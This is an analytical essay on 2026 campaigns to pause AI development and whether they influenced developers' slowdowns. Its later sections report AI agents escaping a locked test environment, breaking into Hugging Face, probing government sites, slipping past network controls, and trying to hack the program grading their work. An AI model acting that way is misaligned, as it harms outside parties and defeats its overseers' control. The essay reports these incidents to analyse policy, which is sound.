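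Attendance in San Francisco shows no such growth. Stop the AI Race's event page for the 21 March march lists 189 people as having gone (Stop the AI Race, 2026). One of the speakers estimated about 150 and thought that virtually all of them had come because they knew someone else who was going (*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*). Campbell reported only "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march began (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined the July march, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

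Turnout then fell. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people on 17 September, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported the same number outside OpenAI on 20 October. Both protests were on working days, and the organisers announced the first only two days ahead, so the low turnout doesn't prove that interest had faded. Still, few people came even though researchers' warnings were getting heavy news coverage and the protests were in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

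A march may not be the best use of supporters anyway. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes an alternative modelled on the American sugar lobby, in which 10,000 committed volunteers, ideally 20 for each MP, would write to their MPs and ask for meetings whenever Parliament dealt with AI. A march of 1,000 is fewer than two people for each of Britain's 650 constituencies, while 20,000 sign-ups would be about 30. The September sign-ups could matter more than the November march if the branch can get people to do more than fill in a form. It has little money for this, as it was spending about £100,000 a year and that spring had no funding secured beyond the end of June.

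### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April, between the two San Francisco marches, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in the city. The suspect is Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was 20. Goldman reported that he also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building.

PauseAI and StopAI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server, an online chat forum, two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." StopAI said he had introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

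These accounts come from the groups themselves, which had good reason to distance themselves from him. But the accounts are specific, and nothing in them suggests that either group encouraged him. They don't show whether talk of imminent extinction influenced him. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who had warned about radicalisation, pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US urges activists to understand how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, the Bath researcher, warned that ignoring such groups' concerns could feed resentment.

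The attack immediately created at least one problem for the campaigners. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, and had to answer questions about the firebombing. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, told Goldman that some members were worried about being linked to the attack. She thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

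Any lasting effect of the attack on support is hard to find. The July march in the same city was probably at least as large as the one in March, and the British campaign's large surge came five months after the attack. But turnout is a poor test, because the people most likely to have been put off were sympathisers who would never have marched. Polls taken just before and just after the attack would be better evidence. The July organisers seem to have thought that some people needed reassuring, since *You should come to the AI protest* promised a legal, nonviolent march with a police escort throughout.

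### A promise to stop if everyone else stops

Michaël Trazzi first put the conditional demand to Google DeepMind during his hunger strike in 2025. His new group, Stop the AI Race, put it to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, and to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July. The companies' leaders have often argued that none of them could slow down alone, and the demand accepts this by asking each company to slow down if the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem that summer.

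A conditional promise to pause also costs a company far less than pausing alone, which cost $4 billion in the earlier invented example of two rival companies. A company that makes this promise stops only if its rivals do, so it gives up only the chance to race ahead while they are idle. That chance was worth $2 billion in the same example. If the company's leaders put the probability that its rivals will stop at 5%, the promise has an expected cost of $100 million. The stronger of the two imaginary campaigns over a defence contract threatened losses of $184 million, which would be enough to win this promise.

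The promise has a low expected cost largely because the company doesn't expect to have to keep it. If the chance of a general halt rose above about 9%, the expected cost would exceed $184 million and the same campaign would fail. But a chief executive who sincerely preferred a joint halt would lose nothing by promising, so refusing would suggest that he wanted one less than he claimed.

Employees can support this demand more easily than earlier ones, such as protesters' February 2024 call for OpenAI's engineers to abandon advanced AI altogether. *You should come to the AI protest* told staff at the companies that they could march for a goal their employer had already "gestured at" without committing to it. It suggested that worried employees make a small conditional promise of their own, agreeing to come only if several colleagues came too. It also pointed out that employees, unlike the nurses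 and artists on the march, could say they were building the technology and still wanted it to slow down. A large group of employees would have put real pressure on a company, but there is no count of how many came.

A public statement is easy to check, which a pause is not. Outsiders can't see whether Google has cancelled a training run, but they can look up what Demis Hassabis has said. The difficulty is that executives rarely answer with a plain yes or no. Stop the AI Race recorded three answers that came close:

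- Hassabis said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause. The marcher who wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* remembered his words as "I think so".
- Dario Amodei said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race, which they were not.
- OpenAI's charter has long included a promise to stop competing if a safety-minded project gets close to artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI would then help that project, so the promise would not stop anyone's training.

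The group's invitations list nothing comparable from Elon Musk and no outright refusal from anyone. In March the organisers treated Hassabis as having more or less agreed, and Trazzi had written that Hassabis "finally agreed". By the time Stop the AI Race announced its second march, it was asking Hassabis again, along with Amodei and Altman. Before that march, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others verifiably did so and systems existed to check them. Sloan thought this came close to the spirit of the demand. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) replied to language of this kind that expecting to do something is not the same as committing to it.

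He was right about that, but even a firm commitment would have let the companies keep training. If all the chief executives had made the promise on the same day, every company could have gone on training the next morning without breaking its word, because each would have been waiting for the others to stop. The promise needs a date. One solution is for each company to promise to stop on a named day, provided that all the others have signed the same promise by then. American states have used a similar device in a compact on presidential elections, in which each member agrees to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined. It works because anyone can see which states have signed. Trazzi may have had something similar in mind when he told Campbell that "once we have everyone agreeing" it would be possible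 to enforce a pause.

Enforcement is the harder part. Some versions of the demand require rivals to stop "credibly", but nobody has said who would judge that. Any company that wanted to continue could point to one rival it didn't trust. In July the organisers added China to the condition, which answered a common objection but made the promise less likely to take effect. In the earlier example, the chance that all four of a company's rivals would keep their word was 66%. Adding six equally reliable Chinese developers lowers it to 35%. The companies would need inspectors who could track chips and data centres across borders, which a march can't provide.

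Companies can also abandon promises they have published. In February 2026, a few weeks before the first San Francisco march, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, and Trazzi gave this as a reason for marching. A conditional promise would still be useful, mainly because a company that had made one would find it awkward to lobby against a treaty that required the same thing.

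### A wider coalition

Pull the Plug began in Britain at the end of 2025. According to Transformer, its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor. They want citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI should develop. In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partners for the October walkout, including the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, Public Citizen and National Nurses United. Only a few, such as Stop the AI Race, exist mainly to campaign about AI.

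The campaigners gain people and experience from this. Public Citizen has lobbied Congress since the 1970s, and National Nurses United is the largest American union of registered nurses. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth brought similar advantages to the campaign against GM crops. Legislators may also take more notice when people who disagree about much else make the same request. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI's global organisation, told the February crowd that people with concerns ranging from safety to art had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

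Many of them had not reached quite that conclusion. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* is by a marcher who came because they expected superintelligent AI to kill everyone, but who was otherwise optimistic about the technology. Speakers complained about monopolies and about nuclear power for data centres, and some of the crowd chanted "Stop the slop", meaning low-quality AI output. In the discussion afterwards, one table reported that the only point all its members agreed on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp. The marcher would consider another PauseAI protest, but probably not one run jointly with a group they disliked. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that running the march jointly had made it bigger and that the dilution had done little harm.

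Sloan's reason for marching in July supports the writer's complaint. He said he came because the organisers had one clear demand that a company could conceivably meet, and that he would have stayed at home if the theme had been that AI is bad. That crowd was mixed too. Trazzi quoted a prediction by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half would come from groups opposed to data centres and similar causes. A march can evidently unite such people around a precise demand, at least briefly. But by October the signs outside OpenAI included "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

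Because the demands are mixed, a government could pay artists whose work developers had used, limit the water that data centres draw and convene a citizens' assembly, and many of the marchers would count this as a victory even if no company had cancelled a training run. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to the 5 December march, calls for democratic oversight and regulation but doesn't mention a pause. It offered separate blocs for climate campaigners, trade unionists, students and others. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported that hundreds of people followed giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg through London, and that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon.

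Of the coalition's causes, only opposition to data centres could slow frontier training without anyone agreeing to a pause, because developers need data centres to train large models. But a limit on building them in one country would probably shift most of the construction to another.

PauseAI's British branch describes job losses and autonomous weapons as a "good stepping stone" towards thinking about extinction, and PauseAI now campaigns on job losses in the same way. Weapons may be the more promising issue, because research by Social Change Lab, reported by Transformer, found that they were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced his action against Anthropic, Transformer's reporter asked some marchers about the dispute, and they had not been following it.

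### From company offices to governments

Stop the AI Race changed its target in September. Trazzi wrote that Amodei and Altman had called for government intervention, that the US government had not responded, and that the group would ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency over AI and impose a pause within the city. This was a strange choice, because the companies' largest data centres are outside San Francisco, and even a sympathetic mayor could have done little more than inconvenience the staff at their offices in the city.

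Irreplaceable's walkout a month later was aimed at Congress, which was a better target. The protesters had a bill to support, since Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed in early September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. But a walkout is an odd way to press Congress. Workers normally walk out to cost their own employer money, so a nurse who leaves a hospital in protest at OpenAI hurts the hospital. The union might get further by bargaining over which AI systems hospitals buy, since developers want large customers like hospitals.

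PauseAI had always wanted a treaty, and its British branch now took that demand to the government. Its February march went past company offices, while the November one ended at Downing Street. The branch also has smaller aims in Parliament, where it wants a law on liability for harm from AI and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill so that the AI Security Institute would be told about attacks that use AI in new ways. It helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches. Progress has been slow. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* recalled hearing that only one or two MPs had come to a film screening the branch held in Parliament. PauseAI also trained volunteers in lobbying at a 2026 conference, which included meetings with politicians, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

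On 15 September, the day of the branch's Downing Street protest, Louise Haigh, deputy to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, said that the government needed to "heed the warnings" from people "at the forefront" of developing AI. Those insiders had probably influenced her more than the protesters had. A month later, Britain still had no law specifically regulating AI, according to a House of Commons Library report that CiudadCCS cited.

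Turning to governments makes sense because they can supply the starting date, inspectors and penalties that the conditional promise lacks. Experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the developers themselves wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown. But appealing to governments also takes pressure off the companies, because an executive can agree with protesters' demands for federal legislation without changing what the company does.

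Irreplaceable's model is the nuclear freeze movement, which drew about a million people to Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982. The comparison is closer than Irreplaceable's website suggests, because the freeze campaigners also wanted a conditional pause, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons together. They addressed this demand to governments, which could watch much of each other's arsenal by satellite. Irreplaceable says the two capitals "stepped back from the brink" after the march, but it leaves out that the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983 and that the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe later that year. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and historians still argue about how much the marchers contributed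 to it.

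## 2026: executives back a slower pace, and whether campaigners caused it

In 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of a slower pace, and Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their training. None of them agreed to a general pause, and much of what they offered depended on other companies or governments.

| Date | Who | What they offered | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
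| January | Demis Hassabis, at Davos | "I think so", on whether he would support a pause | Everyone else joins |
| 4 June | Anthropic | An expectation that it would slow down or pause | Others verifiably do the same |
| 28 July | Staff at several developers | A request for US help in building tools to slow AI down | For use only if it becomes necessary |
| September | Dario Amodei | Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | None |
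| 30 November | Amodei | A delay of at least six weeks to the next model, and a 14-day wait before a new model helps build another | None |
| 30 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | Limits on how far AI may exceed people | Developers agree on them |

### What they said

Hassabis gave his answer about four months after Michaël Trazzi asked him for almost the same promise outside DeepMind's offices. But he was replying to a hypothetical question, and he didn't give a date or a way to check that the others had stopped.

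Anthropic's June statement made it the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* adds that a typical Anthropic engineer was producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Six days after the statement, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei also wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

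In the July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported 1,134 signatures on the first day and more than 1,200 by the next. The count was about 1,337 when Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had signed, wrote about it. Three-quarters of the first day's signatories worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, and only 62 at Meta.

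OpenAI endorsed the staff statement as a company. It wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a passage reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had responded to an earlier "at some point" from OpenAI by insisting that the point was now. Three weeks after endorsing the staff statement, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training.

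By early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said more bluntly that he believed no developer had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Sloan (2026) quoted him in *Pacing consensus* and saw a consensus forming among the industry's leaders.

About a week later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, and wrote that the second would need government support because some useful forms of coordination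 are legally difficult. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman and Musk responded favourably, and Axios reported in December that Hassabis had also backed the call.

The evaluators resemble the public-interest group in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme because they would see what the company sees. But Amodei's plan does not give them the right to sue.

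In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The government would be able to block the training or release of a model if its safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Amodei still differs from the campaigners on pausing, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

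Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

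A limit needs a unit, and Pachocki had suggested one a week earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that he wanted to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p₁, then p₂, and so on through a text of N tokens, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

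A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one third, perplexity falls to 3. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity for every developer's models.

This measure is much more exact than "more powerful than GPT-4", the threshold in the 2023 letter. Anyone with access to the model and an agreed text could calculate it. But it can miss large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Such training can make a model far better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure was easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.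 His objection seems right, and it is awkward for OpenAI because reinforcement learning was the training it had stopped in August.

### What the companies did

| Developer | Newest models since September | Training delayed or stopped in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | The next model's pretraining, from November to January at the earliest |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (by November) | Two weeks of reinforcement learning in the summer; its newest models from 25 September, with one run abandoned |
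| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon (by late October) | None known |

All three companies kept releasing stronger products after their leaders backed a slower pace. The release dates come from Anthropic's announcement and from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests new models.

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident it disclosed on 21 July, in which its agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some of that work had since resumed, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman said a new model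 would still arrive soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" level for cyberattacks, and slowed work on it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 1 September the company confirmed that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards, but it held Astra back for no more than about two months, and the public was using the model by October.

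The September stop went further. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that on the 25th OpenAI halted training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, adds that OpenAI would begin a new run instead of restarting the affected one. That is a real change of conduct, since the company discarded work it had paid for. ChatGPT was unaffected. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within about two months, so either the halt ended fairly quickly or it did not affect that model.

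Outsiders can't check much of this. 刘 relayed online commenters' suspicion that a company might blame safety when a training run was going badly. OpenAI did have disappointments to explain. Its revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion and Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion. Being that far behind also gave OpenAI a strong reason to hurry, so it had more to lose by stopping voluntarily, which makes the safety explanation somewhat more credible. The safeguards cost money too. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitored.

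Anthropic's delay is the closest any developer came to what campaigners had wanted, because it applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a new model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). The company acted without waiting for promises from its rivals, so on this point it did more than the marchers' conditional demand required.

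Six weeks is less than a quarter of the six months that the Future of Life Institute had asked for, and Anthropic was moving faster than in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Even if all progress stopped during the delay, which it would not, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would equal 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic would still advance 77% further than it had the year before.

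It also requires a wait of only 14 days before a new model can be used to help build the next one, while Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

Meta took the opposite position. A day after OpenAI announced its slowdown, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg saw the real danger as a few companies controlling AI. Neither Meta nor xAI is known to have delayed a training run, although Musk had welcomed Amodei's call.

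### Security incidents

Incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's slower pace. The company stopped training soon after the Hugging Face attack and again in September, and both times it gave a specific failure as the reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the attack and the evidence about Astra. There is some doubt about which failure by OpenAI's own models prompted the September halt. Condon notes that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, while 北京商报 points to an agent that slipped past network controls on 20 September to reach a public chatbot.

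The attack also worried Amodei, who runs a competing company. He wrote that a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading their work. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

But incidents can't fully explain why executives backed a slower pace. Anthropic made its June statement before the Hugging Face attack became public, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay. CNN reported in August that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during testing, but Meta did not slow down. Incidents seem to have influenced companies whose leaders were already worried.

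### Faster progress and automated research

The first reason Amodei gives for a slower pace is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation. This reason fits Anthropic's timing better than the incidents do, because the company was already warning about automated research in June. An estimate by METR, an outside group, supports him, although Anthropic had invited METR in and supplied the data.

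The evidence can't establish how frightened the executives were. Claiming that your product is almost too powerful to control is also good advertising, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in 2023.

Amodei uses the same reasoning to reject the 2023 letter. He links to it and says that slowing down "made little sense back then", because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He judges a pause by what people would do with the extra time. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research alone, but governments could have used the time to set up the regulators and audits that the letter proposed, even though the models were weak. Much of that proposal closely resembles what Amodei now wants Congress to enact, and a country that had spent three years building such institutions would be better prepared to do what he asks.

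### Pressure from staff

The July letter is weak evidence of employee pressure, although employees had more leverage than street protesters and the letter came only three weeks before OpenAI announced its slowdown. Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI all signed it, so employees were hardly defying management. Nobody threatened to resign over it, and it contained no demand that a company could refuse. The Hugging Face disclosure had also come a week before the letter. Nor can the letter have caused Anthropic's statement, which came out in June.

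There is better evidence of influence from inside the company. In early September, Pachocki expressed hope for voluntary slowdowns. On 23 November he proposed shared limits, and seven days later Altman and Brockman proposed a version of the idea to the whole industry. Pachocki, the chief scientist, may have persuaded Altman, the chief executive, which is an ordinary way for a company to change its policy. Equally, the three may have already agreed on the policy, and Pachocki may have been testing it in public.

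### Public opinion

Most Americans agreed with the campaigners that AI was developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of adults said so, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all of them.

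The AP-NORC poll can't have prompted Amodei's September essay or OpenAI's halts, because it came out afterwards. The opinions it measured were older, but they are a poor explanation for a change in the summer of 2026, because most Americans had already supported a pause in 2023 and the companies had carried on.

Public opinion could have influenced the companies through politicians. Condon reports that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down and build guardrails. But President Trump, whose administration would have had to enforce any federal rule, said in the same week as OpenAI's September halt that the US would not be "putting on brakes". The companies therefore slowed parts of their training with no clear prospect that the federal government would force them to. They may have feared what a later Congress would do, and this could have played some part, particularly in their proposals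 for legislation.

### Commercial interest

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules to protect its own position. Karpf, who has spent years dissecting technology executives' manifestos, made a related point in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that Amodei was asking for a slower race while he was winning it and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

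A law that slows every developer could benefit the leader. In an invented example, the company with the best model earns an extra $1 billion a month until a rival catches up in three months. If the law delays every developer's next model by two months, the lead lasts five months and the company earns another $2 billion. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In Luders's terms, he is asking the government to reduce the concession cost.

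The same calculation weakens the accusation of self-interest when a company waits alone. If rivals don't wait too, a six-week delay halves the leader's three-month lead and costs it $1.5 billion. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Self-interest therefore explains the proposed law much better than it explains what Anthropic did in November.

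Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. If investors reward caution, waiting cost the company less than it appears. But one day's price is weak evidence, and Anthropic had been trading for only six days, too few to establish how its shares normally move. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the shares had also fallen below their $83 offer price a week before, so they may simply have been recovering.

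The theory also doesn't predict who supported a slowdown. OpenAI and xAI were behind Anthropic, and both Altman and Musk welcomed the September proposal. Meta was behind too, but Zuckerberg argued against OpenAI's approach. The accusation does not explain much, because it fits Anthropic, the two companies chasing it and, with a different motive, Meta, which disagreed.

### The campaigners

The best evidence that campaigners influenced executives is Hassabis's answer at Davos, which came soon after Trazzi's demand. Anthropic's June wording, which described a verifiable slowdown joined by others, is also close to the marchers' demand. But the 2023 letter had already asked every leading developer for a verifiable pause, so the idea was not the marchers' alone. The similarity shows that campaigners and companies were discussing the same problem, but it doesn't establish who influenced whom.

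As the year went on, the companies moved away from the campaigners' terms. Amodei refuses a general pause, and OpenAI wants limits that developers would raise over time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, combines joint action by developers with government monitoring and international collaboration, which PauseAI could partly welcome. But it does not include PauseAI's central demand, a halt while governments build those arrangements.

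The timing further weakens the case that campaigners caused the/change. San Francisco's protests were small and shrinking in September, when OpenAI stopped training and Amodei published his first essay. London's large march took place nine days before the 30 November announcements, but it was aimed at the government, and Anthropic had been due to start pretraining that month. Much of the influence went from developers to campaigners, since a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and news of the hacking incidents had brought PauseAI's British branch its surge of sign-ups.

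The 2023 protests also can't have caused Amodei's concern about AI, since he says he was working on its risks by 2016, seven years before PauseAI existed.

OpenAI would very likely have halted its training in 2026 even if no one had protested outside its offices, and Anthropic would probably have delayed its model too. The campaigners may have made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down without sounding eccentric, as the 2023 letter's organisers had hoped, and they helped keep people asking the question that Hassabis answered. Journalists and lawmakers who had heard the case for a pause for three years also knew what to ask when the incidents began. Such influence is plausible but almost impossible to measure from outside. Internal emails like those leaked from Google during the Maven dispute might show whether anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic mentioned the protesters before deciding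 to hold back a training run, but none have become public.
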